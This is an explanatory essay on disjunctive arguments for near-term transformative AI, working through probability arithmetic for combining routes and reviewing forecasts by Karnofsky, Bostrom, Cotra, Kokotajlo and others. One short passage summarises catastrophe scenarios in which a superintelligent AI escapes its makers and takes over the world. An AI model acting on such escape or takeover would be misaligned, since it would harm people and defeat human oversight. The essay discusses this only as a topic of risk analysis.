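# Disjunctive arguments for near-term transformative AI, and how they have fared

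## What a disjunctive argument about AI timelines claims

A disjunctive argument about AI timelines holds that very powerful AI is likely to arrive fairly soon because any one of several lines of development would be enough to produce it. The name comes from logic, where a disjunction is a statement of the form "A or B". Someone who reasons this way does not need to know which line of development will work, but does need to estimate how likely it is that all of them will fail over, say, the next fifteen years. Conjunctive arguments instead list conditions that must all hold before such AI can exist, and each further condition lowers the odds.

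Disjunctive reasoning about AI timelines was in print a decade ago. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, and said it was important to his view that there are "a large number of possible paths" to it. At the time, he ran Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker that was about to make the risks of advanced AI a priority.

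### The terms

Karnofsky roughly defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He found this too loose for forecasting, so he added a more detailed definition that AI could meet in any of three ways. AI systems might do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. They might perform, at about the cost of human labour, the jobs that made up most full-time employment or over half of all wages in 2016. Or a technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, might drive the transition directly. For example, a system that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments would qualify if it sped up technology as much as the industrial revolution did, even if it were useless at most other things people do.

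In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser complained that people confuse the term with talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to a much more modest change. He meant a change as large as the one that followed the first industrial revolution. When he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, that change was far larger than the effects of the Black Death and of both world wars. The definition still leaves room for argument about whether a given change qualifies. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compared four published definitions and judged all of them somewhat ambiguous.

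Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, gives a concrete test in *Foom & Doom 1*: the AI can write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human intervention. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, instead require the versatility and proficiency of one well-educated adult. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, requires a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", which seems to include specialists' work and is much harder than matching one adult. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) collects these and other definitions and rejects them as inconsistent or unachievable. Whether or not that criticism is right, two forecasts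 of "AGI by 2035" may be about different events.

The definitions also differ in logical structure, which affects the forecasts. Karnofsky's detailed definition of transformative AI is itself a disjunction. Any of three kinds of system would satisfy it, which makes the event more likely whatever one assumes about how such systems could be built. The AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues is closer to a conjunction. It divides cognition into ten areas worth ten points each, and only a score of 100% counts as AGI. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, earned full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Its total was 57%, up from 27% for GPT-4 in 2023. A system could transform the economy without being able to store such memories, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation. A forecaster who appeals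 to "many paths" may mean different ways to build one thing or different things that would all count, so it helps to check which is meant.

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which a stated level of AI arrives. A 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2080 would outline one. Karnofsky gave only one point, at least 10% by 2036, which is compatible with very different beliefs about the rest of the century. A timeline is short when much of its probability lies within about ten years.

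A route is one distinct way the event might happen, for example by training ever larger language models until they can do research unaided. A paradigm is the basic approach that most leading systems share. The current one uses large neural networks that developers train first to predict text and then by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and training strengthens whatever scored well.

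### The argument in premises

With these terms the argument is short.

1. There are several routes to transformative AI.
2. Each of them has a real chance of succeeding by some date D.
3. Their failures are not too closely tied together.

Therefore the chance that at least one route succeeds by D is well above the chance for any single route.

The conclusion is only that the combined chance is higher than the chance of any single route. Three independent routes with a 1% chance each give a combined chance of about 3%, which is still tiny. To conclude that timelines are short, a forecaster needs sizeable probabilities in the second premise, and these have to come from evidence about each route, not from the form of the argument. Each route also has its own requirements, all of which must be met. Scaling, for example, needs money, chips, electricity and data, and performance must keep improving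 as these increase.

Different evidence bears on each premise. Premise 1 depends on whether the proposed routes are distinct, since two names for the same research programme make one route, and on whether any serious alternative to the present approach exists. For premise 2, the evidence on existing methods is what systems can do now, how fast that has changed, and whether the inputs can keep growing. There is less evidence on a new paradigm, mainly how often the field has produced one before, how long each took to become useful, and how much effort is going into the search.

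Premise 3 depends on the obstacles that several routes share. A collapse in investment or a law that halted large training runs would hurt nearly everyone who builds AI. A missing scientific idea could do the same if every approach turned out to need it. In the extreme case, where the routes only ever fail together, adding a second route does not raise the chance that at least one succeeds. How much the routes share depends heavily on what one assumes they are. Byrnes guesses that a brain-like algorithm could learn to human level on something like one consumer graphics card. A shortage of data centres would stop the scaling of language models and could also hold back a new paradigm that needed the same giant data centres, but it would barely affect Byrnes's route if he is right.

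The record of past forecasts is valuable but hard to interpret because it tests all three premises at once. If a forecast predicted transformative AI too early, the forecaster may have counted too many routes, overestimated their chances of success, or overlooked something that blocked them all.

### Arguments about catastrophe have the same form

The phrase "disjunctive argument" is used at least as often about whether AI will cause a disaster as about when transformative AI will arrive. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, objected that debate had focused on one scenario, in which a single superintelligent system escapes from its makers and takes over the world. He set out alternatives at each step. The system might break out, or its owners might release it because a competitor had done the same. It might be superintelligent,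 or just very good at something dangerous such as cyberwarfare. Any one of many combinations could lead to disaster, so refuting the best-known scenario does not remove the risk.

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* compares two well-known models of existential risk from AI. In the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's model, six conditions must all hold for power-seeking AI to cause an existential catastrophe. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, instead models catastrophe as the result of any one of several conditions. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) also argues disjunctively about AI capabilities. It says that AI able to do science and engineering would have many advantages over people, including speed, and that several of these would each be enough for it to outperform humans quickly.

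None of these is an argument about when transformative AI will arrive. A person can consistently expect it within ten years or in a century, and in either case expect it to go well or think it will probably be fatal. The evidence differs too, since measurements of what AI systems can do bear on timing, while the question of catastrophe depends on what such systems would aim at and how well people could control them. An early arrival would leave less time to prepare, but a high probability of arrival by some date does not by itself justify a high probability of catastrophe, or the reverse. What follows concerns arrival only.

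### Scaling, and how new a "new paradigm" has to be

A disjunctive argument can list many routes to transformative AI, but most of the current debate is about two. The first is scaling, which means applying more computation, data and money to broadly the same methods. The second is discovering a new paradigm. AI systems that speed up AI research could advance either route.

"New paradigm" is a much vaguer idea than scaling, which developers have used for years to produce each generation of language models. In the 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander suggests thinking of AI methods as a family tree and asking where the first AGI would branch off from today's language models. An older common ancestor would mean a larger change. His tree starts with neural networks in the 1950s, followed by modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer in 2017, chat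 training in 2022 and extended reasoning in 2024.

The smallest change on this scale is a new training stage that leaves the network design unchanged. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, the researcher Abram Demski counts two of these. A model trained only to predict human text can at best match what humans have written in quantity. In 2022 OpenAI added reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model learns from human judgements to tell better answers from worse ones, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the second model rates highly. This raised the limit, in principle, to what people can recognise as good, which is more than they can write themselves. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers followed in 2024. The model attempts a problem with a long chain of written reasoning, and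 training reinforces the chains that end in a correct result, so no human needs to judge the answer. Demski took this second change as evidence that the leading laboratories can alter their methods when the old ones stop producing gains.

A medium-sized change would replace the network design, as the transformer did in 2017. The transformer, which underlies today's language models, lets a network relate each word in a passage directly to other words, however far apart, and suits hardware that can process large amounts of text in parallel. Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer and prominent critic of language models, expects the needed change to be about this large. According to Alexander, LeCun thinks the first AGI may well use deep learning but will not be a language model.

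The next broader category is deep learning itself, which means training many-layered networks on large amounts of data so that they learn useful features without engineers specifying them. Gary Marcus, another long-standing critic, expects AGI to combine insights from deep learning with something else. Byrnes is also near this end of the range. He expects a learning algorithm like that of the human cortex, which builds understanding from scratch without depending on imitating human text.

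How often new paradigms arrive depends on how large a change counts as one. If a new training stage counts, the field produced two between 2022 and 2024, and the claim that AGI needs another is no reason to expect a long wait. If only a change as large as deep learning counts, there has been none since about 2010. Someone who says "we need a new paradigm" therefore says little about dates unless they specify how large a change they mean. Both recent training stages are now part of the standard recipe, so the progress they produced can be wrongly counted twice, once as evidence for scaling and once as evidence for new paradigms.

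### Doubting language models while expecting AGI soon

Someone who concludes that AGI is a long way off because language models will never become AGI is also assuming that nothing else will get there soon.

Byrnes makes the first claim about as strongly as anyone. He thinks that language models will not reach superintelligence with more data, more reinforcement learning or any other addition. He still estimates, with little confidence, that AGI is "probably 5–25 years" away. His reason is that the human brain shows that some learning algorithm can found companies and invent sciences, people are looking for it, and he suspects it is fairly simple. This reasoning does not depend on recent progress in chatbots. LeCun gave a similar answer in October 2024. MIRI's *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* quotes him as saying that human-level AI would take "several years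 if not a decade", though he added that it could take much longer.

One could dispute whether either man's timeline is short, since a range of five to twenty-five years falls mostly outside the ten-year window. But their views show that doubts about language models count against only one route to AGI. Suppose a reader gives scaling a 10% chance of producing AGI within ten years and a new paradigm a 40% chance. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 46%, and ruling out scaling would lower it only to 40%. These numbers are invented, but anyone with similar estimates can dismiss language models and still have a short timeline.

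The main disagreement is over the 40%. A sceptic can answer that short timelines became common mainly because language models succeeded, and that without that success there is little reason to expect a breakthrough this decade. Neuroscience, for example, is an old field and has not yet found the brain's learning algorithm. Benson-Tilsen makes a related argument against Demski, that a strong mind requires many algorithmic ideas, which evolution found through an enormous search, and that researchers have few of them so far. If he is right, the same missing ideas could hold back both scaled-up language models and most of their would-be successors, and the third premise would fail along with the second.

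## Why several possible routes bring the likely date forward

Having several approaches would help less if the same missing ideas held all of them back, and an example shows how much less. Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving by 2035 through scaling, a 15% chance through a network design that replaces the transformer, and a 10% chance through a learning algorithm like the brain's. These figures, like all others here without a named source, are invented for illustration. The forecaster wants to know the chance that at least one route succeeds by 2035.

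### How far the total can vary

Suppose first that the routes are independent, so that the success or failure of one says nothing about the others. The easiest way to the answer is through failure. Scaling has an 80% chance of failing by 2035, the new design 85% and the brain-like algorithm 90%. The chance that all three fail is 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.90, or 61.2%, which leaves 38.8% for at least one success. In general, for routes with chances p1, p2 and p3:

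P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)(1 − p3)

Adding the three chances gives 45%. That is too high if the routes are independent, because the sum counts a future twice if two routes succeed in it. The sum would be right if no two routes could both succeed by 2035, for instance because the world had only enough advanced chips for one of them.

At the other extreme, the total is just 20%. Suppose success depends only on how hard human-level intelligence is to build, and the three approaches differ only in how hard a problem they can solve. Then the new design succeeds whenever the brain-like algorithm does, and scaling succeeds whenever the new design does. The two weaker routes add nothing to the total because they work only in futures where scaling also works.

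If a forecaster knows only the individual chances of the three routes, the total chance that at least one succeeds could be anywhere from 20% to 45%. It cannot be lower than the largest single chance, because something succeeds whenever scaling does. It cannot be higher than the sum, because the sum counts each successful future at least once. The figure for independent routes is near the top of this range, and it gets closer to the top as the chances shrink. Assuming independence therefore makes short timelines look too likely if the routes tend to fail together, and it can understate the total only slightly if they do not.

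### The earliest date

The calculation so far has used a single deadline. To extend it to a timeline, which covers every date, one can treat the arrival date of transformative AI as the earliest date on which any of the separate routes would succeed. If one route would succeed in 2040, another that would succeed in 2060 does not affect the arrival date.

Reliability engineers use the same arithmetic for components that can fail in several ways. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, part of a handbook from the American standards agency, compares the ways of failing to runners in a race, where the component fails when the first runner finishes. If they are independent, the chance that the component survives to a given time is the product of its chances of surviving each one. Its hazard rate, the chance per year that it fails given that it has not failed yet, is the sum of the separate hazard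 rates. The same mathematics applies to AI, with arrival in place of failure.

Suppose two independent routes have constant hazard rates, with median arrivals 20 and 30 years from now. A constant hazard rate equals ln 2 (about 0.693) divided by the median, so the rates are about 3.5% and 2.3% a year. The combined rate is 5.8% a year, which gives a combined median of 12 years. By year 12, the faster route has a 34% chance of having arrived and the slower one 24%, but the chance that at least one has arrived is 50%. A third such route with a median of 60 years would bring the combined median down to 10.

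If transformative AI required both of the original routes to succeed, it would arrive on the later of the two dates. The forecaster would then multiply the chances of arrival by year t instead of the chances of failure:

P(both by year t) = (1 − 2^(−t/20)) × (1 − 2^(−t/30))

If work on both parts proceeds in parallel, the probability that both are complete reaches 50% at about 44 years. If work on one part could not begin until the other was complete, the median would be 60 years. The same two forecasts can therefore give a median of 12, 44 or 60 years, depending on whether one success is enough and, if not, whether the work can proceed in parallel.

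A second route brings the date forward only if it has a real chance of arriving before the first, so the gain also depends on how uncertain the dates are. Suppose the forecaster was sure that one route would arrive between years 15 and 25, and the other between years 25 and 35. The medians could still be 20 and 30, but the faster route would always arrive first, and the combined median would stay at 20.

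Constant hazard rates give each route a sizeable chance in the first few years, which makes the effect look large. They are also unrealistic for a technology that requires several advances. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a forecasting report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) pointed out that his simplest models made AGI more likely in the first year of research than in any later year. When he assumed that AGI required achieving several separate goals, the yearly chance started very low, rose, and then slowly fell. He found this more sensible, since AGI seemed more likely to appear in 1970 than in 1957. If each route's hazard rate starts at zero and rises in proportion to time, medians of 20 and 30 years combine to about 17 years, instead of the 12 that constant rates give. This brings the date forward by about 3 years instead of 8.

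### A second route as a fallback

In the race that NIST describes, the runners may not look over their shoulders at one another. AI developers do look. A laboratory that sees scaling stall can move its staff and money to something else, and one that sees scaling succeed may never seriously try the alternatives. For two routes, this formula allows for such reactions:

P(at least one) = p1 + (1 − p1) × p2

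Here p1 is the chance that scaling succeeds by the deadline, and p2 is the chance that the second route succeeds by then, given that scaling does not. The formula is exact however the routes are related. But p2 is hard to estimate, and it can be far from the chance the forecaster would give the second route without knowing how scaling turned out.

Suppose scaling has a 60% chance of producing transformative AI by 2035, and a forecaster asked only about a new paradigm gives it a 20% chance. If the two are independent, p2, the chance that a new paradigm succeeds if scaling fails, is also 20%, and the total is 68%. But the forecaster's 20% may be low mainly because scaling works in most futures, and nobody pursues a new paradigm in those. If a new paradigm succeeds only where scaling fails, its whole 20% falls within the 40% of futures where scaling fails, so p2 is 50% and the total is 80%.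 Scaling's failure might instead be a sign that human-level intelligence is harder to build than it looked. If that lowers p2 to 5%, the total is only 62%.

Scott Alexander's essay on Astral Codex Ten gives a reason to expect a relatively high p2. He argues that the leading laboratories will not risk pursuing new paradigms while scaling still works. If it stopped working, he expects they would spend a few months in confusion and then try proposals they already have. This would help only if at least one proposal were good enough, which cannot be determined from the formula.

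A fallback that starts late can still make transformative AI likely eventually, but it adds much less to the chance by 2035 than one that starts early. Suppose a serious search for a new paradigm would have a constant hazard rate and a median time to success of ten years. Searching from 2026 to 2035 would give it a 46% chance of success. If the laboratories started only in 2031, after concluding that scaling was failing, the four remaining years would give it a 24% chance.

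### An obstacle that blocks every route

If the routes share an obstacle, the failure of one suggests that the others are less likely to succeed. The obstacle could be missing ideas, and *Views on when AGI comes* adds that people may have to find many of them in sequence.

Suppose such an obstacle has a 50% chance of being present in the earlier example, where the routes have chances of 20%, 15% and 10%. No route succeeds by 2035 if it is present, and the routes are independent if it is absent. To keep the same overall chances, each route's chance must double when the obstacle is absent, to 40% for scaling, 30% for the new design and 20% for the brain-like algorithm. The chance of at least one success is then 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 66.4%. Because the obstacle has a 50% chance of being absent, the total is half of that, or 33.2%.

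| Chance that the obstacle is present | Each route's chance if it is absent | At least one success if it is absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20%, 15%, 10% | 38.8% | 38.8% |
| 50% | 40%, 30%, 20% | 66.4% | 33.2% |
| 75% | 80%, 60%, 40% | 95.2% | 23.8% |
| 80% | 100%, 75%, 50% | 100% | 20% |

The forecaster gives scaling a 20% chance of success, so the chance of an obstacle that blocks every route can be at most 80%. If it is exactly 80%, the total chance of success falls to its lower limit of 20%, and the other routes add nothing to it.

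A 50% chance that an obstacle blocks every route lowers the total by less than six percentage points, from 38.8% to 33.2%, because the original 20%, 15% and 10% already allow for the obstacle. A forecaster who chose those numbers assuming that nothing would block the whole field has to lower each of them too, and the total is then half of 38.8%, or 19.4%. Two people can therefore agree on the chance for each route and for the obstacle, yet end up about 14 points apart because only one of them has already allowed for the obstacle in the route estimates.

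If the routes may share an obstacle, the failure of one should also lower estimates for the others, because it makes the obstacle more likely to be real. With independent routes, the new design's chance would stay at 15% if scaling had failed by 2035. With a 50% chance of a shared obstacle it would fall to about 11%, and with a 75% chance to under 4%. These are the values of p2 to use in the fallback formula. Conversely, someone who began with a 75% chance of an obstacle and then learned that it did not exist should raise the total from 23.8% to 95.2%. If such an obstacle is plausible, finding out whether it exists may improve timeline estimates more than careful study of any one route.

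### Combining routes and averaging hypotheses

Someone who is unsure what transformative AI requires should average the forecasts under rival hypotheses, not combine them as if they were separate routes. Suppose one hypothesis is that today's methods are enough, which would put the chance by 2035 at 40%, and the other is that they are not, which would put it at 5%. Someone who finds the two equally plausible should say 22.5%. This weighted average is called a mixture, and no choice of weights can raise it above 40%, the more optimistic figure. Treating the hypotheses as independent routes would give 43%, which is wrong because only one of them can be true.

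The same distinction affects dates. If two routes with constant hazard rates and medians of 20 and 30 years are both open, the median time until one of them succeeds is 12 years. If there is only one route, and the forecaster gives those two forecasts equal weight, the median is about 24 years.

Davidson used a mixture to estimate how likely AGI was by 2036, given only the effort put into AI since 1956 and its failure so far to produce AGI. By AGI he meant programs that could do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He treated each increment of effort as a trial that might have succeeded, and his answer depended heavily on how he measured effort. His central assumptions gave 4% when he measured it in calendar years, 8% in researcher-years and 15% in computation used to develop AI systems.

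Davidson gave each measure an initial weight of 30% and put the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. A simple weighted average gives 8.1%, close to his published estimate of about 8%, which included some further adjustments. The three measures were rival ways of estimating one probability, so having three of them was no reason to expect AGI sooner. Treating them as independent routes would have wrongly given about 25%. His percentages date from 2021 and are of little use for judging the outlook now, but the method is still sound.

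Adding a hypothesis to a mixture can lower the overall probability, whereas adding a hopeless route to a combination leaves it unchanged. In one of Davidson's models, putting an initial weight of 20% on AGI being impossible cut the chance of AGI by 2036 from 12% to 7.9%.

Decades without AGI can lower a forecast that averages over several hypotheses, because they are evidence against hypotheses under which it was likely to come early. Davidson gave equal weight to three hypotheses, under which the first year of AI research had a 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 chance of producing AGI. With fixed weights, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 9.5%. After he updated the weights on the failure up to 2020, the most optimistic hypothesis kept only about 7% of the weight and the forecast fell to 5.4%. By contrast, if a forecaster were certain of the two constant hazard rates in the earlier example, the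 median would still be 12 years away after five years without success. In practice nobody is certain of the hazard rates, so forecasters should usually revise their forecasts somewhat as years pass without AGI.

A forecast can use both calculations. The shared-obstacle example averages over a world with the obstacle and a world without it, and the routes combine only when the obstacle is absent. A forecaster should combine the items on a list if they are things people might build and any one of them would be enough, but average them if they are competing claims about how hard the task is.

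### What follows from the form alone

Adding a route cannot lower the overall chance of transformative AI by a given date if the other routes' chances stay the same, because an extra way to succeed cannot turn a success into a failure. That condition might not hold in practice, for example if a new research programme takes staff away from older ones. A list of routes therefore cannot by itself support a later date than the best route on it. Arguing for later dates requires giving the routes lower chances, finding obstacles that they share, or showing that each route requires more than it seemed to.

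This also makes the argument easy to misuse. Suppose a forecaster gives scaled-up language models a 20% chance of leading to transformative AI, then splits that route into "transformers" and "other language models" and gives each 20%. The formula for independent routes now gives 36%, although the forecaster has learned nothing. Double counting can also affect an overall estimate. Someone who gives transformative AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2035 "by any means" has in principle already included every route, so they shouldn't raise that estimate when someone lists the routes, unless the list includes one they had overlooked.

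The three independent routes together give a 38.8% chance of arrival by 2035, almost double the chance from the best route alone. That is still below 50%, so the median arrival date is later than 2035. At 13% each, it would take five independent routes to get just past 50%.

The median also depends on what happens after 2035. If the three routes' hazard rates are constant from late 2026 onwards, the median is around 2039. Suppose instead that scaling cannot succeed after 2035, because money and chips run out, while the other two routes' hazard rates stay the same. The chance by 2035 is still 38.8%, but the median moves to about 2042. If none of the three routes could succeed after 2035, the chance would stay at 38.8%, so there would be no median date.

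## Published arguments that list many routes

Formulas for combining routes need a list of routes and an estimate of each one's chances as inputs. Four works published between 2014 and 2025 argue for particular lists of very different things. Two list technologies, one lists imaginary projects that would all use the same enormous supply of computing power, and one lists possible histories of the decade to 2035.

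### Bostrom's five paths

In chapter 2 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed five paths to superintelligence, an intellect that would greatly exceed human performance in virtually every domain. That is a higher bar than AGI or transformative AI. Programmers might write an artificial intelligence. Neuroscientists might copy a human brain into a computer, which he called whole brain emulation. Biologists might make people much cleverer, for example by fitting many rounds of embryo selection into a single human generation. Engineers might connect brains directly to computers. Or a large network of people and machines might become superintelligent as a group. According to Katja Grace's notes on the book, *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014), Bostrom inferred that having several possible paths makes it more likely that we will reach superintelligence somehow.

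Brain emulation is the clearest case of a route that could succeed or fail independently of the others. Technicians would preserve a brain, cut it into thin slices and photograph them through microscopes. Software would trace the connections between the neurons, add a model of how each type of neuron behaves, and run the resulting simulation on a powerful computer. Bostrom explained in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation, 2014) that this would take very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough.

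He argued about whether superintelligence would arrive and left open when. According to *SRG 4*, a later instalment of the reading group, he argued that the number of paths should make us more confident of getting there "eventually". In The Conversation he said he had no strong opinion about timing. The only date he mentioned, a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2050, came from a survey of AI researchers. Many slow paths can make eventual arrival nearly certain while leaving almost no chance of it within ten years.

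Bostrom also did not think the five routes were equally promising. He judged brain-computer interfaces unlikely to produce superintelligence. Implants carry serious health risks, the eyes and ears are already hard to improve on as ways of getting information into the brain, and the brain's own processing would probably be the bottleneck anyway.

He also expected the paths to affect one another. *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, a reader's notes on the book, quotes him as thinking it fairly likely that AI would finish first even if emulation advanced quickly. Partial emulations could supply ideas for "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows from the brain without copying it exactly. Enhanced humans would also speed up AI because they would be better at computer science. Emulation research and human enhancement might therefore matter mainly because they speed up AI. If a forecaster's estimate for AI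 already includes that help, adding it again under another path would count it twice.

In a comment on Grace's notes, the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a continuum between copying the brain in detail and learning useful principles from it. He said better neuroscience could improve other kinds of AI well before anyone had a cheap emulation that could replace a human, and he took this as a reason to think emulation was somewhat unlikely. A commenter on *SRG 4* wrote more bluntly that "there aren't really many paths, and they are not independent." This commenter thought organisations were already about as intelligent as they could become and biology had its limits, which left only emulations and AI. Another reader replied that a team of people with better and better AI tools has no upper limit. The commenter answered that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. That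 seems right, and it makes the network path mostly a way of using AI.

The number five is somewhat arbitrary. Bostrom's article in The Conversation also lists five ways to reach superintelligence, but they differ from the five in his book. Three are ways to build AI: loosely imitating the brain, working from mathematical first principles, and relying on brute computational force. Another is whole brain emulation, and the last combines human enhancement with better institutions. The article leaves out brain-computer interfaces, which the book includes. The difference between the two lists is not a reason to change an estimate of the chance of superintelligence.

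### How much computation it would take

Bostrom's paths have no common measure of how close each one is, though computation is one possible measure for AI itself. One brute-force method Bostrom considered was rerunning evolution on computers. Christiano compared Bostrom's estimate of the computation this would require with what money could buy in 2014. Even $500 billion would have bought too little by a factor of between 10^10 and 10^20, and 35 more years of hardware progress at the existing rate would have reduced that shortfall by a factor of only about 10^5.

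Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, based a forecast on this measure in a 2020 draft report usually called Biological Anchors. She asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative model using only the methods of 2020. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. OpenAI used about 3 × 10^23 of them to train GPT-3 that year.

Nobody knew how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, so Cotra made six estimates by analogy with biology. The lowest starts from the computation a human brain does between birth and adulthood, about 10^24 FLOP before she adjusted it upward. The highest, about 10^41 FLOP, covers the nervous systems of all the animals in our evolutionary history. Of the four in between, one uses the size of the human genome as a guide to how large the model must be, and three start from a neural network about as powerful as the brain.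 Those three differ in how long the model must act before feedback shows whether it did well. Training takes far more computation if feedback comes after months rather than seconds.

Cotra treated each estimate as a spread of possible values and took a weighted average. The three estimates based on neural networks got 65% of the weight between them, evolution and the genome got 10% each, and a human lifetime got 5%. The last 10% covered the possibility that none of these amounts of computation would be enough. The combined estimate had a median of roughly 10^35 FLOP. To turn this into dates, she projected how fast computing would get cheaper, how much more developers would spend, and how much algorithmic progress would reduce the computation needed. Her median date was around 2050.

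This is a mixture, so having six estimates instead of three does not in itself make the date earlier. But the estimates can also be read as the resources needed for different ways of building the same thing. If more than one way would work, the lowest estimate among them is the one that matters. Which reading is right depends on whether the anchors describe what training requires or what people might choose to do.

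### Kokotajlo's five projects

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, reversed Cotra's question in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021). He imagined that computers had become a trillion times faster (12 orders of magnitude, or OOMs) in 2016, and asked what people could have built with them by the end of 2020. The largest AI projects could then have used about 10^35 FLOP, close to Cotra's median.

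He sketched five projects. OmegaStar is a descendant of AlphaStar, the DeepMind system that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. It would have a network the size of a human brain and train on thousands of games as well as on predicting text and images. Amp(GPT-7) would start with a vastly larger successor to GPT-3, then use an evolutionary search to write programs out of prompts to that model, keeping and varying the ones that worked best. Crystal Nights would evolve intelligent creatures in a simulated world. Skunkworks would combine very detailed engineering simulations with an automated search for better designs. Neuromorph would simulate a brain from imperfect data and use the spare computation to fill in what scientists did not know.

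These five systems need not all be AGI, because the question was about transformative AI. Skunkworks might transform the economy by designing better machines, without being able to hold a conversation.

Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that something in this imagined world would be transformative. He would have said 99% based on his own reasoning alone, but he lowered the figure to allow for unknown problems and for people who disagreed with him. He thought each of the five projects was likely to succeed. If they were independent, a 60% chance for each would give the 99%, and 37% for each would be enough for the 90%.

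The projects are not independent, though. Amp(GPT-7), Crystal Nights and Skunkworks all rely on evolutionary search, so all three would be less likely to succeed if search at that scale mostly found ways to get a high score without doing anything useful. The reduction from 99% to 90% amounts to a 9% chance that something blocks every project at once, and a reader who thinks general intelligence needs an idea that nobody had in 2020 will want a much larger reduction.

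The 90% also assumes the trillionfold increase in computation. All five projects would have to wait for that increase, so anything that slowed it would delay them all. Kokotajlo therefore needed Cotra's model to get from his probability to a date. Cotra put about half her probability on a requirement of 10^35 FLOP or less. He argued that someone who put 80% there should have a median about ten years earlier than hers, around 2040 instead of 2050. The size of the shift depends on how fast computation grows. If cheaper chips, larger budgets and better algorithms together increased effective computation tenfold every three years, a thousandfold reduction in the median requirement would bring the date forward by nine years.

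A reviewer praised the post for starting with a fixed amount of computation and asking what one could do with it. Forecasters usually imagine a technology and ask how much computation it needs, which assumes that building it would be a sensible use of that computation, when something easier or better might be possible with the same amount. But the reviewer found the five examples weak because they describe how much computation goes in and leave the reader to assume that something impressive comes out. Skunkworks, for instance, uses six of its twelve orders of magnitude for the simulations and six for the search, and the post does not show what designs would result.

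The reviewer's most telling example was Amp(GPT-7). The search would use about 10^34 FLOP, roughly as much as training the model. The post's version would run about 50,000 steps, with about 50,000 candidate programs per step. With the compute used to train GPT-3, someone could already have run a smaller version, with about 1,600 steps, 1,600 candidates per step and 10,000 evaluations per run. The reviewer asked why nobody had done so and, if 1,600 steps were too few, why 50,000 would be enough.

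Kokotajlo agreed that he could have done much more to show that the designs would be transformative. He could have cited scaling laws (the regular relationships between a model's size, its training and its performance) and AlphaStar's success as reasons to expect OmegaStar to excel at all games. He left this out mainly because he lacked space and time, but he was also uneasy about publishing detailed designs for AGI. He had hoped that critics would explain why particular designs would fail. He thought the post's main contribution was isolating the disagreement that mattered most for timelines. He said he could have made much the same point with six extra orders of magnitude of compute, though not with three.

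The reply does not answer the objection as it applies to the five projects. Being unable to say why OmegaStar would fail does not show that it would work, and listing four more designs for which the same is true does not help much. The post is more useful for finding where two forecasters disagree. Someone who accepts Cotra's projections but still expects a much later date has to assign a lower probability than she does to 10^35 FLOP being enough for transformative AI, and can then try to say what would be missing.

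### A model that takes the earliest date

*Paths to high-level machine intelligence* (2021) gives a more systematic list, with seven pathways to machines that can do almost all the economically relevant information-processing that people do, or can quickly learn to do it. The paper describes part of a computer model from Modeling Transformative AI Risks, a collaborative project that mapped the main disagreements about advanced AI and how they bear on one another.

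| Pathway | Needs besides computing hardware | Basis for the hardware requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary algorithms | An environment that selects for general intelligence | The computation in natural evolution, less a saving for human engineering |
| Current deep learning with ordinary improvements | Enough of the right data | A weighted average of five estimates, reduced as algorithms improve |
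| Deep learning combined with symbolic reasoning | Workable symbolic methods | The deep learning figure, adjusted up or down |
| Ideas from cognitive science | An understanding of how human minds learn | One human lifetime |
| Whole brain emulation or simulation | Scanning, neuroscience, a body for the brain to control, and social acceptance | The detail at which the brain must be simulated |
| Neuromorphic AI | Knowledge of the brain's low-level processes | One human lifetime |
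| Other methods | A new idea | No separate estimate |

Four of the five estimates behind the deep learning figure come from Cotra's report with small changes. The fifth extends the trend in deep learning systems' benchmark scores as computation grows. The modellers use the evolution estimate twice. They average it with the other four to estimate how much computation deep learning needs, and they also use it as the computation needed for a separate pathway, in which people would actually evolve an intelligence.

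The pathways are combined as a race, a model from reliability engineering, so machine intelligence arrives on the earliest date that any pathway succeeds. Most of the pathways succeed as soon as there is enough hardware and the other requirements are also in place.

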